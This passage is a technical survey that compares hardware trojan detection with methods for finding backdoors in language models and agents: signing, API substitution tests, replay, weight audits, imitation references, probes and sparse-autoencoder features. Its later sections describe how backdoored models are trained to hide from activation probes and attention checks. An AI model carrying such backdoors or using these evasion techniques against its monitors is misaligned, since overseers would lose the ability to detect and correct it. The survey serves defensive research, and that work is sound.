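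In simulations with a trojan that took up less than 0.01% of the circuit, the method detected 94.1% of infected arithmetic units and wrongly flagged 0.9% of clean ones. For a digital filter, the figures were 93.4% and 2.3%. The team also tested ten programmable chips, two of which contained a trojan, and correctly identified the two infected chips and the affected region.

Self-referencing still needs an outside reference, because the engineer has to know how much S varies between clean chips. In the test on real chips, the limits on S came from eight chips known to be clean. Two of those eight were also the clean test cases, so the experiment barely tests for false alarms. Simulations of the design could supply the limits instead, but then the engineer has to trust the design file.

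### Hashes and signatures

A chip's design file lists every cell that should be there, so a mismatch is a fault. No such document exists for an agent, because a developer can write down some rules but can't list the correct action for every request, web page and email the agent will handle. Comparing two agents can show that they differ, but a person still has to judge whether an attack, a legitimate update or chance caused the difference.

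Comparing files does not require examining the agent's behaviour. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes how this works for models. The publisher computes a hash of each file, collects the hashes in a list and signs the list with a cryptographic key. The user checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with those in the list. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a standard format for such signatures.

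Hashes have no equivalent of process variation, because changing one bit of a file changes its hash. A valid signature therefore rules out tampering between signing and checking, even by the site that hosts the file. CoSAI advises publishers to sign as early as possible, since an insider could alter the model between training and publication. It also advises users to check the signature again just before loading the model.

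A signature does not protect users when the publisher is the attacker, as with postmark-mcp, and SilentCall's poisoned weights would carry a valid signature. CoSAI's scheme also lets publishers sign statements about a model's benchmark scores, and SilentCall's publisher could sign accurate ones. Google (2025) says on its security blog that signing protects users if the training infrastructure is trustworthy.

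Legitimate changes to a model, such as fine-tuning or quantization, alter its hashes just as an attack would. Whoever makes the change can sign the new version, but users then have to trust that person too. Someone who wants a quantized copy can avoid this by checking the publisher's signature on the original weights and doing the quantization themselves. That doesn't protect them if the publisher planted a backdoor that quantization activates.

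### Testing whether a rented model is the advertised one

A company that rents a model can't verify it by hashing its file, because the company only sends requests that name the model and receives text back. As *One Token Is Enough* (2026) points out, nothing in that exchange proves which model wrote the text. A provider can save money by serving an older version, a cheaper model or a heavily quantized copy. The customer's best option is to compare the provider's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model.

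Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the customer has to compare distributions of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this by counting the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Let A(P,P) be the average count for two answers from the trusted copy, A(Q,Q) for two from the provider, and A(P,Q) for one from each. The test statistic is

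M = A(P,P) + A(Q,Q) − 2 × A(P,Q).

If both sources serve the same model, the three averages are equal apart from sampling error and M is close to zero. If the models differ, answers from the same source tend to agree more than answers from different sources, and M rises. The customer rejects the provider's claim if M is larger than it would be in 95% of comparisons between identical models, so the test wrongly rejects a faithful provider 5% of the time.

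With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long, the test detected quantization and watermarking with a median power (the probability of detecting a difference that exists) of 77.4%. It was much weaker at detecting a switch to 16-bit precision, which changes a model very little. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial offerings of four Llama models in summer 2024, at less than a dollar each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. If all 31 had been faithful, the test would have wrongly flagged one or two by chance.

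The test also detects fine-tuning, which matters more for backdoors. When a model had been fine-tuned for 42 steps on programming examples, the test detected the change more than half the time, even though its prompts asked for continuations of Wikipedia articles. If a provider fine-tuned a backdoor into a rented model, the test might therefore detect the change with ordinary prompts. Gao and colleagues didn't try this with a backdoor, so this is a plausible guess.

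*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later found that the test's power stayed below 20% for smaller quantized models and was often near 5%, no better than chance. For larger models, the test also did no better than chance when a provider substituted another model in only 20% of answers. A compromised provider could substitute a model only when a trigger appeared, in which case the customer's test prompts would all reach the genuine model.

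Other tests use different statistics. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each of the provider's answers against answers from a local copy of the model, typically 100 per prompt. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. *One Token Is Enough* asks for a single token, such as a random number between 1 and 100, which makes each query very cheap. It then compares how often each number comes up.

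*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to three services that resell access to well-known models. One service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers to mathematics and science questions that differed statistically from the official models' answers. According to the paper, passing the test does not prove that a service faithfully provides the official model, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

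### Replaying a provider's answers

The simpler check of rerunning a request on a trusted copy and looking for an identical answer rarely works, even when the provider is honest. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite an experiment in which the same model received the same input 1,000 times, always choosing its most likely next token, and produced 80 different outputs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly affects the result, and that order depends on the hardware and on how busy the server is. Once a rounding difference changes one token, the rest of the answer can change too. These differences make it harder to compare a model with a trusted copy, as process variation does for chips. *IMMACULATE* (2026) concludes that a model's output has no well-defined "ground truth" execution for an auditor to check against.

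Karvonen and colleagues keep the two runs aligned by feeding the provider's own answer through the trusted copy. At each position, the copy predicts the next token from the text the provider has produced so far. The provider and the checker also share a random seed, the number that fixes the random part of each choice. The model gives every possible token a score, adds noise determined by the seed and picks the token with the highest total. The checker measures

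d = (total for the token the copy would pick) − (total for the token the provider sent).

When the tokens agree, d is zero. More than 98% of tokens agreed when the provider was honest, so the checker looks for gaps that are larger or more frequent than rounding would explain.

This method detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 output tokens. Subtler changes, such as lower precision in the model's working memory, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. If the provider also sends compressed records of the model's activations, two tokens are enough to detect 4-bit quantization. But these records show only that the right model could process the text, because a dishonest provider could write the text some other way and compute matching records afterwards.

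Differences in hardware and software limit the method's precision. For the study's largest model, with 30 billion parameters, ordinary differences between two kinds of graphics processor hid a small change in sampling temperature. Another widely used software package produced differences about as large as those from the reduced-precision memory. Karvonen and colleagues left this package out of their main "honest" group, but acknowledge that users have to decide how much difference to accept. A stricter limit catches more tampering but also flags more honest providers.

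Unlike tests with sample prompts, replay can be run on the agent's real work after the fact, so nobody has to guess the trigger. If a provider's altered model added a malicious call to a real task, a clean copy would probably have predicted quite different tokens there. Karvonen and colleagues did not test backdoors, and their standard score averages over many tokens and caps extreme values, so one short call could go undetected. To catch occasional errors, they recommend scores that give more weight to rare, large gaps, which would be better for detecting such calls.

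The customer needs the model's weights to run a replay, which rules out most proprietary models. If the published weights contain the backdoor, the trusted copy makes the same malicious call and the provider passes the check. For SilentCall, even a perfect replay would only confirm that the provider was serving the poisoned model unaltered.

### SilentCall's weight audit

To catch a malicious publisher, the defender needs a reference that the publisher did not make. Pallakonda and colleagues used the matched clean model as that reference. Fine-tuning always moves a model's weights away from the base model's, so they asked whether the poisoned models had moved farther than the clean one.

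They compared each weight matrix with the same matrix in the base model, using a random sample of 100,000 weights. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures the difference between two sets of numbers as

D = the largest value, over all x, of |F(x) − G(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of the fine-tuned weights at or below x and G(x) is the same share for the base model. D is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Each model's drift is its largest D over all the matrices measured. The team also compared activations on 500 untriggered prompts, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are.

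| Model | Measure of distance from the base model | Matched clean model | Poisoned model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Largest weight drift | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| 4B | Largest weight drift, equal training steps | 0.0030 | 0.0058 | 1.95 |
| 4B | Activation divergence | 5,877 | 6,136 | 1.04 |
| 8B | Largest weight drift | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |
| 8B | Largest weight drift, equal training steps | 0.0280 | 0.0352 | 1.25 |
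| 8B | Activation divergence | 7,521 | 9,021 | 1.20 |

The poisoned models drifted farther than their matched clean models on every matrix measured. The audit needs a matched clean model because drift also varies between models. In the table, the clean 8B model drifted four times as far as the poisoned 4B one, so no fixed limit on drift would have separated clean models from poisoned ones. The weight-based detector in *Malice in Agentland*, which had no matched clean model, flagged nearly every harmless task.

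The poisoned models trained for 398 steps and the clean model for 200. To check whether longer training explained the difference in drift, the team also measured the poisoned models after 199 steps. The ratios fell but stayed above 1. Training the clean model for 100 more steps increased its drift by only about 5%, so the number of steps explains little of the difference.

The evidence is still limited. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest flagging a model if its weight ratio exceeds 1.3 or its activation ratio exceeds 1.15. With equal training steps, the compromised 8B model exceeds only the activation limit. The 4B model exceeds only the weight limit, and its activation ratio of 1.04 could easily be chance. The limits also come from the same models they separate, with one clean model per size. Nobody knows how much two clean models would differ if they were trained with different random seeds,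 so the audit has no known false-alarm rate.

The audit may be detecting that the poisoned models learned an extra date-dependent behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is harmful. A model that learned a harmless one, such as writing an extra log entry from 2026 onwards, might drift just as far, but the team did not train one. Without that comparison, a high ratio shows only that the suspect learned something the clean model didn't, which would also be true after many legitimate updates.

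The publisher is also the obvious source of the training recipe and clean data that the audit requires. If the publisher's description overstates how heavily the model was trained, the defender's clean model drifts too far and the ratio shrinks. If the description understates it, an uncompromised model looks suspicious. Pallakonda and colleagues have not tested how large an error the audit can tolerate. For now, the audit is best suited to a company that ordered the fine-tuning and can verify the recipe itself.

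### A reference trained to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, build the reference from the suspect, so they don't need a recipe. They run about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect and record its activations at the last token of each prompt. They then train a public model, which they assume is clean, to produce the same activations. The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal processing without learning the backdoor.

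The defender next gives both models a wider set of prompts and measures how far their activations differ. One version of the score for a prompt x is

s(x) = the sum over all layers of (1 − cos θ),

where θ is the angle between the two models' activations at that layer. The score is near zero where the reference imitates the suspect well, and high where the suspect does something that the reference never learned.

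A prompt can score high without containing the exact trigger. One test model had a backdoor that switched on when a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentioned the books. To tell the two apart, the model has to do extra processing whenever the subject comes up, which the reference has not learned to do. The team scored 518 groups of ten prompts using z-scores, the number of standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Plain questions about Harry Potter scored 6.1 and obsession with other fictional series scored 2.7, although neither activated the backdoor. A person reading the highest-scoring groups could work out roughly what the trigger was.

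The table gives results for some of the models. Near misses resemble the trigger but do not activate the behaviour. The ranking score is 1 if the prompt groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour come first, and the last column shows the score for a random order.

| Hidden behaviour | z-score, trigger | z-score, near misses | Ranking score | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter backdoor | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
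| Political slant for government staff who ask about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Hostile reply to a fixed deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Universal jailbreak with a memorised suffix (SPY Lab Trojan 3) | 64.6 | 8.2 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Deliberate failure on multiple-choice tests | 26.3 | 3.4 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Political censorship, Qwen2.5 | 5.0 | −0.3 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Political censorship, DeepSeek | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

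The scores on the triggers themselves are very high for all the planted backdoors, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't use them. The near-miss and ranking results are more relevant, and they are well above chance for most of the planted behaviours but weak for censorship, which may not have been added deliberately. The evaluation also favoured the method somewhat, because the team asked for a few topics close to the triggers, although the language model that wrote the 518 groups wasn't told about any backdoor.

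Triggers without a meaning are harder to find, because a memorised string of characters has no related topics and so no nearby prompt leads to it. In the jailbreak models, requests about weapons and cyberattacks still scored high, so a defender could tell that something had changed the model's refusals. But the reference there came from a different fine-tune of the same base model, and two uncompromised fine-tunes can also differ in what they refuse. Haselhorst and colleagues have no formal way to tell whether such a difference comes from a compromise or from ordinary fine-tuning.

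The choice of public model also affects the scores. In *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, scores on triggers fell from about 7–10 to 3–4 when a Llama model imitated a Qwen model. The weaker signal from near misses can then be indistinguishable from noise. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The method also checks only the end of the prompt, so it could miss a backdoor that activates late in a long answer. An agent that encounters its trigger on a web page after twenty steps would need to be scored at each step.

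The method ranks groups, and some will rank highest even when the model is clean. Someone therefore has to read the top groups and decide whether they suggest a backdoor, an unusual speciality or nothing in particular. Each suspect model also needs its own reference, which takes roughly as much compute as a short fine-tuning run.

An attacker who knows about the method can try to keep the suspect's activations close to those of the public model. The team tested this on the Harry Potter backdoor. Without evasion, the backdoor always fired on its trigger, and the plain Harry Potter questions ranked first of 518 groups. In one evasive version, the questions ranked 31st and the backdoor fired 48% of the time. In another, they ranked 86th and the backdoor fired 13% of the time. The paper concludes that evasion sacrifices the backdoor. This conclusion seems too strong, because an agent that leaks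 passwords on half of its triggered tasks is still dangerous, and few reviewers would read as far as the 31st group.

Haselhorst and colleagues did not test a calendar trigger like SilentCall's. With such a trigger, the dates of the ordinary prompts used to train the reference would matter. If a defender used agent logs from 2026, every prompt would contain the trigger, and the reference would learn to imitate the backdoor too. Logs from 2025 would avoid this, but the defender would then have to put later dates in the evaluation prompts, because otherwise those prompts would lack the trigger that makes the two models behave differently.

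## Looking for traces inside the model

The imitation test works because a backdoor changes a model's internal processing as well as its output. Side-channel measurements of chips rely on the same principle, since a trojan's extra circuitry can change power use or timing even while its payload is dormant.

### Fingerprinting a chip by its power use

In *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting*, Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007) adapted a technique that code-breakers use to extract secrets from a device's power use. The reference, which they call a fingerprint, again comes from a few chips that engineers measure and then take apart. A statistical test shows whether each remaining chip matches the fingerprint when given the same inputs.

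A recording of power use over time is called a power trace. One measurement of one chip has four parts:

r(t) = m(t) + v(t) + e(t) + h(t),

where m(t) is the average trace of clean chips, v(t) is this chip's process variation, e(t) is the noise in this particular measurement, and h(t) is the trojan's contribution, which is zero for a clean chip.

Averaging repeated measurements reduces the noise e(t) but not the process variation v(t). The noise is different each time, so averaging K measurements divides its standard deviation by the square root of K. The process variation is a physical property of the chip and stays the same in every measurement. Suppose that at some moment a trojan adds 0.3 milliwatts, while the noise has a standard deviation of 2 milliwatts and the process variation has one of 5. Averaging 10,000 measurements reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.02 milliwatts, but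 that of the process variation is still 5, so the engineer can't tell whether the extra 0.3 milliwatts comes from a trojan or from slightly different transistors.

Process variation has a pattern, though. A chip with fast transistors tends to draw more power at every moment, so its whole trace moves up. The Karhunen–Loève expansion finds such patterns in four steps:

1. Sample each chip's averaged trace at T moments, which turns it into a list of T numbers.
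2. From the clean chips, compute the covariance matrix, which records how the power at each moment varies together with the power at every other moment.
3. Find the matrix's eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … and eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …. The eigenvectors are directions in which clean chips vary independently of one another, and λⱼ is the variance along uⱼ.
4. Score a suspect chip in each direction by aⱼ = uⱼ · (r − m) / √λⱼ, the number of standard deviations between it and the average clean chip.

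An example with two moments shows why this helps. Suppose clean chips vary with a standard deviation of 5 milliwatts along the direction in which both readings rise together, but only 0.05 along the direction in which one rises and the other falls. A trojan that adds 0.3 milliwatts at the second moment only shifts the readings by about 0.21 along each direction. That is 0.04 standard deviations in the first direction, which is too small to detect, and 4.2 in the second, which is easy to detect. Du and colleagues' comparison of two regions of a chip relies on the same cancellation of shared variation.

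The directions with little variance are also the hardest to estimate. Ten clean chips measured at 1,000 moments can differ in at most nine directions. The other 991 appear to have no variance because the sample is small, and an engineer who treated those zeros as the true variances would flag every new chip.

In *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint*, Jin and Makris describe how Agrawal and colleagues tested the method by putting trojans that took up between 0.01% and 1.4% of the circuit into simulated RSA encryption circuits, at three levels of process variation. Comparing power traces directly failed because the trojan's share of the total power was insignificant. With the more advanced signal processing, Agrawal and colleagues report detecting trojans roughly 0.1% to 0.01% the size of the main circuit. They add that finding even smaller ones in chips with tens or hundreds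 of millions of transistors would require companies to change how they design chips.

Jin and Makris are less optimistic. They think the method works when the trojan is relatively large and process variation is relatively low, but variation in modern manufacturing can reach ±7.5%. They instead measured how long signals take to travel along individual paths, because a trojan too small to affect the chip's total power can still noticeably delay the path it sits on.

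They simulated 990 clean and 800 infected copies of an encryption circuit with ±7.5% variation and recorded 10,432 delays per chip. For each of the circuit's 64 outputs, they reduced each chip's delays to a point in three dimensions and drew the smallest convex shape that enclosed all the clean chips' points. They counted a chip as infected if its point fell far outside at least one of the 64 shapes.

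The method detected every trojan that altered a signal, even though these made up 0.13% of the circuit. Trojans that only tap a signal were harder to detect, although the example Jin and Makris gave, a counter, was six times as large. They concluded that the method needed more work to find this kind. Detection therefore evidently depends more on what a trojan has to disturb than on its size.

The 990 clean chips can't be used to estimate the false-alarm rate, because the shapes were built to enclose them. Even if each of the 64 shapes wrongly excluded only 1% of new clean chips, independently of the others, the full test would flag about 47% of them.

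### A trojan that cuts its own power

An attacker who knows about power fingerprints can design a trojan to evade them, as Jin and Sullivan showed in *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits* (2014). They targeted a circuit that generates random-looking bits for encryption. Their trojan was a large extra block that, once active, replaced part of the generator and made its output less secure. The trojan stayed disconnected from the power supply until its trigger arrived, using a technique that designers of low-power chips often apply to idle blocks to save energy.

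Jin and Sullivan simulated 200 clean and 200 infected chips with ±15% process variation. They measured power at nine places under six test conditions, then applied principal component analysis, which finds directions of variation in the data. Every chip with a dormant trojan fell inside the range of the clean ones. Earlier fingerprinting methods could have found a trojan of that size if it had been drawing power.

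When the trojan switched on, the chip's power use jumped. Comparing different chips could miss this jump, because physical differences between them meant that a chip with an active trojan could still draw less power than another with a dormant one. Jin and Sullivan therefore added a sensor that checks a chip's current throughout its life against limits measured for that same chip at the factory. In simulation, the sensor raised an alarm when the trojan became active. They also manufactured 18 clean and 18 infected chips, whose power measurements agreed with the simulations.

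The chip itself became the reference, so process variation no longer mattered. However, the sensor could detect the trojan only after it began to act.

### What corresponds to process variation in a model

A defender can measure many quantities inside a language model. Each layer produces thousands of activations for every token, and the last layer produces a probability for each possible next token. The defender can also measure how long the software takes to run each layer.

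Measurement noise corresponds to random sampling and rounding differences, which a defender can average away by repeating a run. Process variation corresponds to the harmless differences between clean models, whose weights and activations vary with the random seed, the order of training examples and small changes to the training recipe.

Measuring how much clean examples differ is much harder for the defender than for the chip engineer. A factory makes thousands of chips from one design, so the engineer can compare clean ones. A publisher usually trains a model once, and every download is the same file, so the defender can only learn how much clean models differ by training several. Pallakonda and colleagues did not do this for their weight audit.

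Many detectors avoid the problem by following Jin and Sullivan's approach and comparing a model with itself, looking for inputs that produce unusual activations. But activations also vary between prompts with topic, language and length. If the defender's clean prompts don't resemble the agent's real work, ordinary work looks suspicious, as happened with Watch the Weights and the airline bookings.

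### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is one of the simplest detectors that use activations. To build one for a known trigger, a defender takes these steps:

1. Run a set of triggered prompts and a set of clean prompts through the model, and record the activations h at one layer and one token position.
2. Average each set and subtract: w = (average of h over triggered prompts) − (average of h over clean prompts).
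3. Score a new prompt x by s(x) = w · h(x), which measures how far its activations lie along that direction.
4. Set a threshold, for instance one that 99% of clean prompts stay below, and flag anything above it.

Suppose each prompt has only two activations, with a triggered average of (3, 1) and a clean average of (1, 1). Then w is (2, 0), the two averages score 6 and 2, and a threshold halfway between them is 4. A new prompt with activations (2.8, 4) scores 5.6, so the probe flags it. Its second activation is far from anything in the training sets, but it doesn't affect the score because the two averages are equal there.

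A probe can score highly on a model that has no backdoor. Even a clean model's activations differ between a prompt dated 2025 and one dated 2026, because the date is part of the input, so a probe trained on those two groups could separate them perfectly. A defender can check for this by training the same kind of probe on a clean model.

The bigger obstacle is that a defender normally has no triggered prompts. In 2024, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a way around this in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*. The researchers trained a "defection probe" to pick up a general difference between aligned and misaligned behaviour, hoping that the same difference would appear when a backdoor activated. The probe worked on the sleeper agents they tested, which were models deliberately trained to misbehave on a trigger.

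Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, rebuilt the probe and tested it on a wider range of backdoors. They built it from 50 yes/no questions that mentioned no trigger, each with one answer that fitted an aligned model and one that fitted a misaligned model. The probe was the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer. It worked only moderately well on these backdoors.

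### Features that different backdoors share

Mahmoud and colleagues asked whether unrelated backdoors use the same internal mechanisms. Their backdoors made models drop their safety rules, refuse harmless requests, misjudge the sentiment of a text, or give dangerous advice to users from a particular country. One "password-locked" model refused everything unless the prompt contained a password.

They broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses a model's activations as a combination of many features, of which only a few are active at a time. They then ran the same triggered prompts through the clean and backdoored versions of a model and measured how much each feature shifted:

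shift of feature i = average over prompts of (value in backdoored model − value in clean model).

Both models read the same text, so the trigger's wording alone can't explain a shift. In Qwen3-8B, whose autoencoder has about 65,000 features, five features were each among the ten that shifted most for at least two of three backdoors.

The team tested whether these features cause the behaviour by turning them down on triggered prompts and up on clean ones. The backdoors in these tests had played no part in choosing the features. Turning down one feature cut attack success by 96% for a sentiment backdoor and 79% for the country backdoor. Turning up another produced the sentiment payload on 89% of clean prompts. No single feature controlled all the backdoor behaviour. Turning down the feature that completely stopped the refusal backdoor did nothing to stop the same sentiment backdoor, although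 turning it up produced the sentiment payload on 71% of clean prompts. Results were weaker overall for a second sentiment backdoor, which the team had inserted by editing weights directly, with attack success falling by at most 42%.

The features clearly have some effect, but it may not be specific to backdoors. Mahmoud and colleagues compared each backdoored model with its base model, and a harmless fine-tune that also taught a conditional rule might shift the same features. They suggest that the features encode switching between modes of behaviour, which a company would also want in an agent fine-tuned to write formally to customers and casually to colleagues.

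For detection, the team trained a classifier on ten features from the safety-rule backdoor alone and applied it unchanged to the others. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. The mean-difference probe is the four-step kind, trained on one backdoor and applied to the rest.

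| Model | Classifier on ten features | Best single feature | Defection probe (two versions) | Mean-difference probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.784 | 0.822 | 0.636, 0.528 | 0.651 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.677 | 0.780 | 0.625, 0.594 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.662 | 0.797 | 0.672, 0.698 | 0.672 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.740 | 0.697 | 0.566, 0.655 | 0.650 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.807 | 0.868 | 0.604, 0.739 | 0.629 |
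| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.601 | 0.813 | 0.396, 0.591 | 0.493 |

The classifier beats the probes on five of the six models, though only narrowly on Llama. The best single feature usually does even better, but a defender would have to know in advance which feature to use.

Even 0.8 is too low for an alarm on a busy agent. If the scores of triggered and clean prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1% of clean prompts catches only about 13% of triggered ones. For an agent that handles 100,000 tasks a day, that threshold would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and still miss most attacks. The scores could help decide which runs a person or a slower check should examine first.

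The same features may be more useful during training. Mahmoud and colleagues blocked them while fine-tuning models on poisoned data. On Qwen3-8B, this reduced attack success from 95% to 3% for the safety-rule backdoor and from 89% to 2% for the country backdoor. On the smallest Gemma model, attack success for the country backdoor fell only from 32% to 29%. A company that fine-tunes an agent on traces it doesn't fully trust could try this without knowing the trigger. The method offers little protection against a backdoor already in the downloaded weights, because it targets those that form during the company's own training.

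### Token probabilities and performance counters

Other internal quantities have given weaker results. In ordinary chatbots, a backdoored model may assign unusually high probabilities to the words of its payload. *BackdoorAgent* tested whether this also holds for multi-step agents by comparing an agent's token probabilities with those of a reference model. Payload tokens were slightly more probable on average, but the difference was small and varied between tasks. The resulting detector did only modestly better than chance, even when the attacks succeeded.

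The paper's explanation is that an agent's harmful effects can appear late and mix with harmless reasoning, retrieved documents and tool results. Dilution would account for much of this. If a malicious call takes up 40 of the 4,000 tokens in a run, averaging over the run shrinks any change in those tokens by a factor of 100.

Where the attacker put the backdoor may matter as much. Many of the attacks in the benchmark plant malicious text in the agent's memory or tool results and leave the weights unchanged. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* separates these implants from backdoors in the weights because the two leave different evidence. A clean model that follows a poisoned note processes text normally, so its probabilities may not look abnormal. The *BackdoorAgent* detector's overall result combines all the attack types, so it is weak evidence of how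 well the method would work on altered weights alone.

*(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) imitates hardware side channels most closely. Its trojan sits in the runtime, the software that executes a model on a processor. Developers commonly install runtime extensions to make models faster, and a malicious extension can read and change the numbers passing through it. Checks of the training data or the model file would not examine this software.

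The team tested whether "performance counters" could reveal when the trojan was active. Despite the name, these are mostly summaries of the model's activations rather than processor readings. For each layer, they record the average, spread and entropy of the activations, the share of values at or near zero, and the time taken. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish 150 recordings made with the trojan active from 150 made without it. Its AUROC was 0.492 and its accuracy 48%, no better than guessing.

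With 300 recordings, the margin of error on that accuracy is about six percentage points either way, so the experiment rules out a strong signal but not a faint one. The failure also makes sense because a layer can have many activations, and a trojan that changes a few of them hardly moves the average that the counters measure. Agrawal and colleagues had the same difficulty with total power and overcame it by using the detailed shape of the trace. Rahaman and colleagues likewise suggest finer measurements, or measurements that follow a sequence of runs, but they haven't tested these.

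### When the model has learned to evade the probe

None of these detectors was tested against an attacker who had prepared for it. Models can learn to make a known probe less effective. According to Mahmoud and colleagues' references, the 2025 study *Neural Chameleons* found that models can also learn to evade activation monitors they have not encountered before.

In *What the Model Cannot See*, Russinovich (2026) examined which detectors still work after such training. The backdoor makes a model behave as though it can't see any text between two chosen markers. The model leaves that text out of summaries and denies that it exists. In a test on 18 code files, a normal 80-billion-parameter model reported the planted security flaw in every file. When the flaw lay between the markers, the backdoored version flagged a problem in only 44% of files, about as often as a model that had no access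 to the marked text.

Russinovich arranges the detectors in a "detection ladder", from the easiest to evade to the hardest. Detectors on the bottom rung examine only the model's answers and find nothing unless the tester knows the markers. Those on the next rung are probes that try to read the hidden text from the model's activations. Against simpler versions of the backdoor, they succeeded in 57% to 79% of cases, compared with 2.5% by chance, so the model still carried the information despite the denials in its answers. After training designed to hide this, the success rate of a probe on the final layer fell to between 2.2% and 4.5% on six models with 4 to 120 billion parameters. Probing every layer recovered a faint signal in some of them.

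The detector on the top rung measures attention, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier text. It compares the attention from later text to the marked passage with the attention to an equally long passage just before it. The ratio was between 0.76 and 1.97 in normal models and between 0.0002 and 0.43 in the six models that had evaded the probe. The training that let those six evade the probe had therefore made their backdoors easy for this detector to find.

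Russinovich then trained more versions to evade the detectors. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. The last column shows how often the model could still find a fact inside the markers, so the value should be near zero if the backdoor works.

| Version of the model | Probe accuracy (chance 0.025) | Attention ratio | Finds marked fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | about 1.00 | 1.97 | 1.00 |
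| Backdoor that evades the probe | 0.027 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Trained directly against a probe | 0.30 | 0.03–0.08 | not measured (backdoor destroyed) |
| Trained to keep total attention normal | 0.998 | 7.31 | 1.00 |
| Trained to keep the attention ratio normal | 1.000 | 1.20 | 0.97 |

Only the last version passed the attention test, and it passed because it no longer hid anything. A Qwen model given the same training also had a normal attention ratio, but it still failed to find the marked fact 29% of the time, so part of the backdoor survived. A probe could still recover the hidden text almost perfectly.

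These results suggest that an attacker has trouble evading several different detectors at once. They don't prove that doing so is impossible, as Russinovich acknowledges. One researcher tried three approaches, and a determined attacker could try many more. The attention test can also miss weaker backdoors. One simple backdoor in a 31-billion-parameter model had a ratio of 1.01, well within the normal range, and only the probe detected it.

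A more practical limitation is that most of the ladder requires the defender to know or suspect the markers, and searching for unknown markers failed. A defender who knows the markers can find this backdoor without looking inside the model. Asking eight questions about facts placed between the markers was enough, because normal models answered all eight and the backdoored models answered none.

### What an attacker cannot easily hide

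A transistor that switches draws current no matter who designed the chip. A trojan's maker can make the circuit smaller or disconnect it, but can't change that relationship. Activations have no fixed relationship to what a model does. Suppose one step of a model passes the values h to the next step, which multiplies them by a matrix W. For any invertible matrix A,

(W A⁻¹)(A h) = W h.

A second model could therefore have the values A h where the first has h, and still give the same output. The other operations in a real model restrict A but still allow many choices. A probe direction w taken from the first model may be meaningless in the second.

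The defender can solve this particular problem by training a new probe on the suspect model, because the direction (A⁻¹)ᵀ w gives the same result on A h as w gave on h. This fix is not available for a probe taken from another model or for a published autoencoder. These presumably work on fine-tuned models because fine-tuning tends to leave most of the internal arrangement in place, but an attacker who controls the training can change that arrangement.

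Measuring the server's power use or timing doesn't reveal a dormant backdoor in the model's weights. A standard language model performs the same multiplications for each token whatever numbers its weights contain, so the backdoor uses no extra power and takes no extra time. This makes it harder to find than Jin and Sullivan's trojan, whose circuitry an engineer could at least photograph. When the backdoor activates, an added tool call takes extra time to generate, but the call is already in the log.

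A working backdoor must still leave some internal trace. If every activation at some layer were identical with and without the trigger, everything the model computed from that layer would be identical too, and there would be no payload. Consistent with this, Russinovich found that replacing the marked text with random words changed the backdoored models' internal scores for the next token in all 40 test documents, although by 14 to 23 times less than in normal models. Such a trace is hard for a defender to recognise because any two prompts give different activations.

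An attacker can tailor the trace to a detector only by predicting how the detector works. The version of Russinovich's model trained to keep total attention normal was tested on a different statistic, and the resulting ratio of 7.31 was far outside the normal range. Jin and Sullivan make prediction harder by storing each chip's power limits outside the chip, so an attacker who knows how the sensor works still doesn't know those limits. Someone defending an agent can similarly train new probes after receiving the model, using undisclosed prompts and layers. If the *Neural Chameleons* result holds for backdoors, this will make evasion harder but won't prevent it.

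Evasion can also weaken the backdoor, as it did for Haselhorst and colleagues' Harry Potter model. An attacker who needs the payload to work only once may accept that. Training can't hide the payload's effect on systems that the attacker doesn't control. For example, a stolen password has to leave the company's network, and *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that a model running locally without network access can't send it, whatever its weights contain.

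## Testing rare conditions systematically

A defender can also try to trigger a payload before deploying the agent, because a running payload has effects that training can't hide. Chip engineers have the most developed methods for triggering such rarely activated behavior.

### How MERO builds its tests

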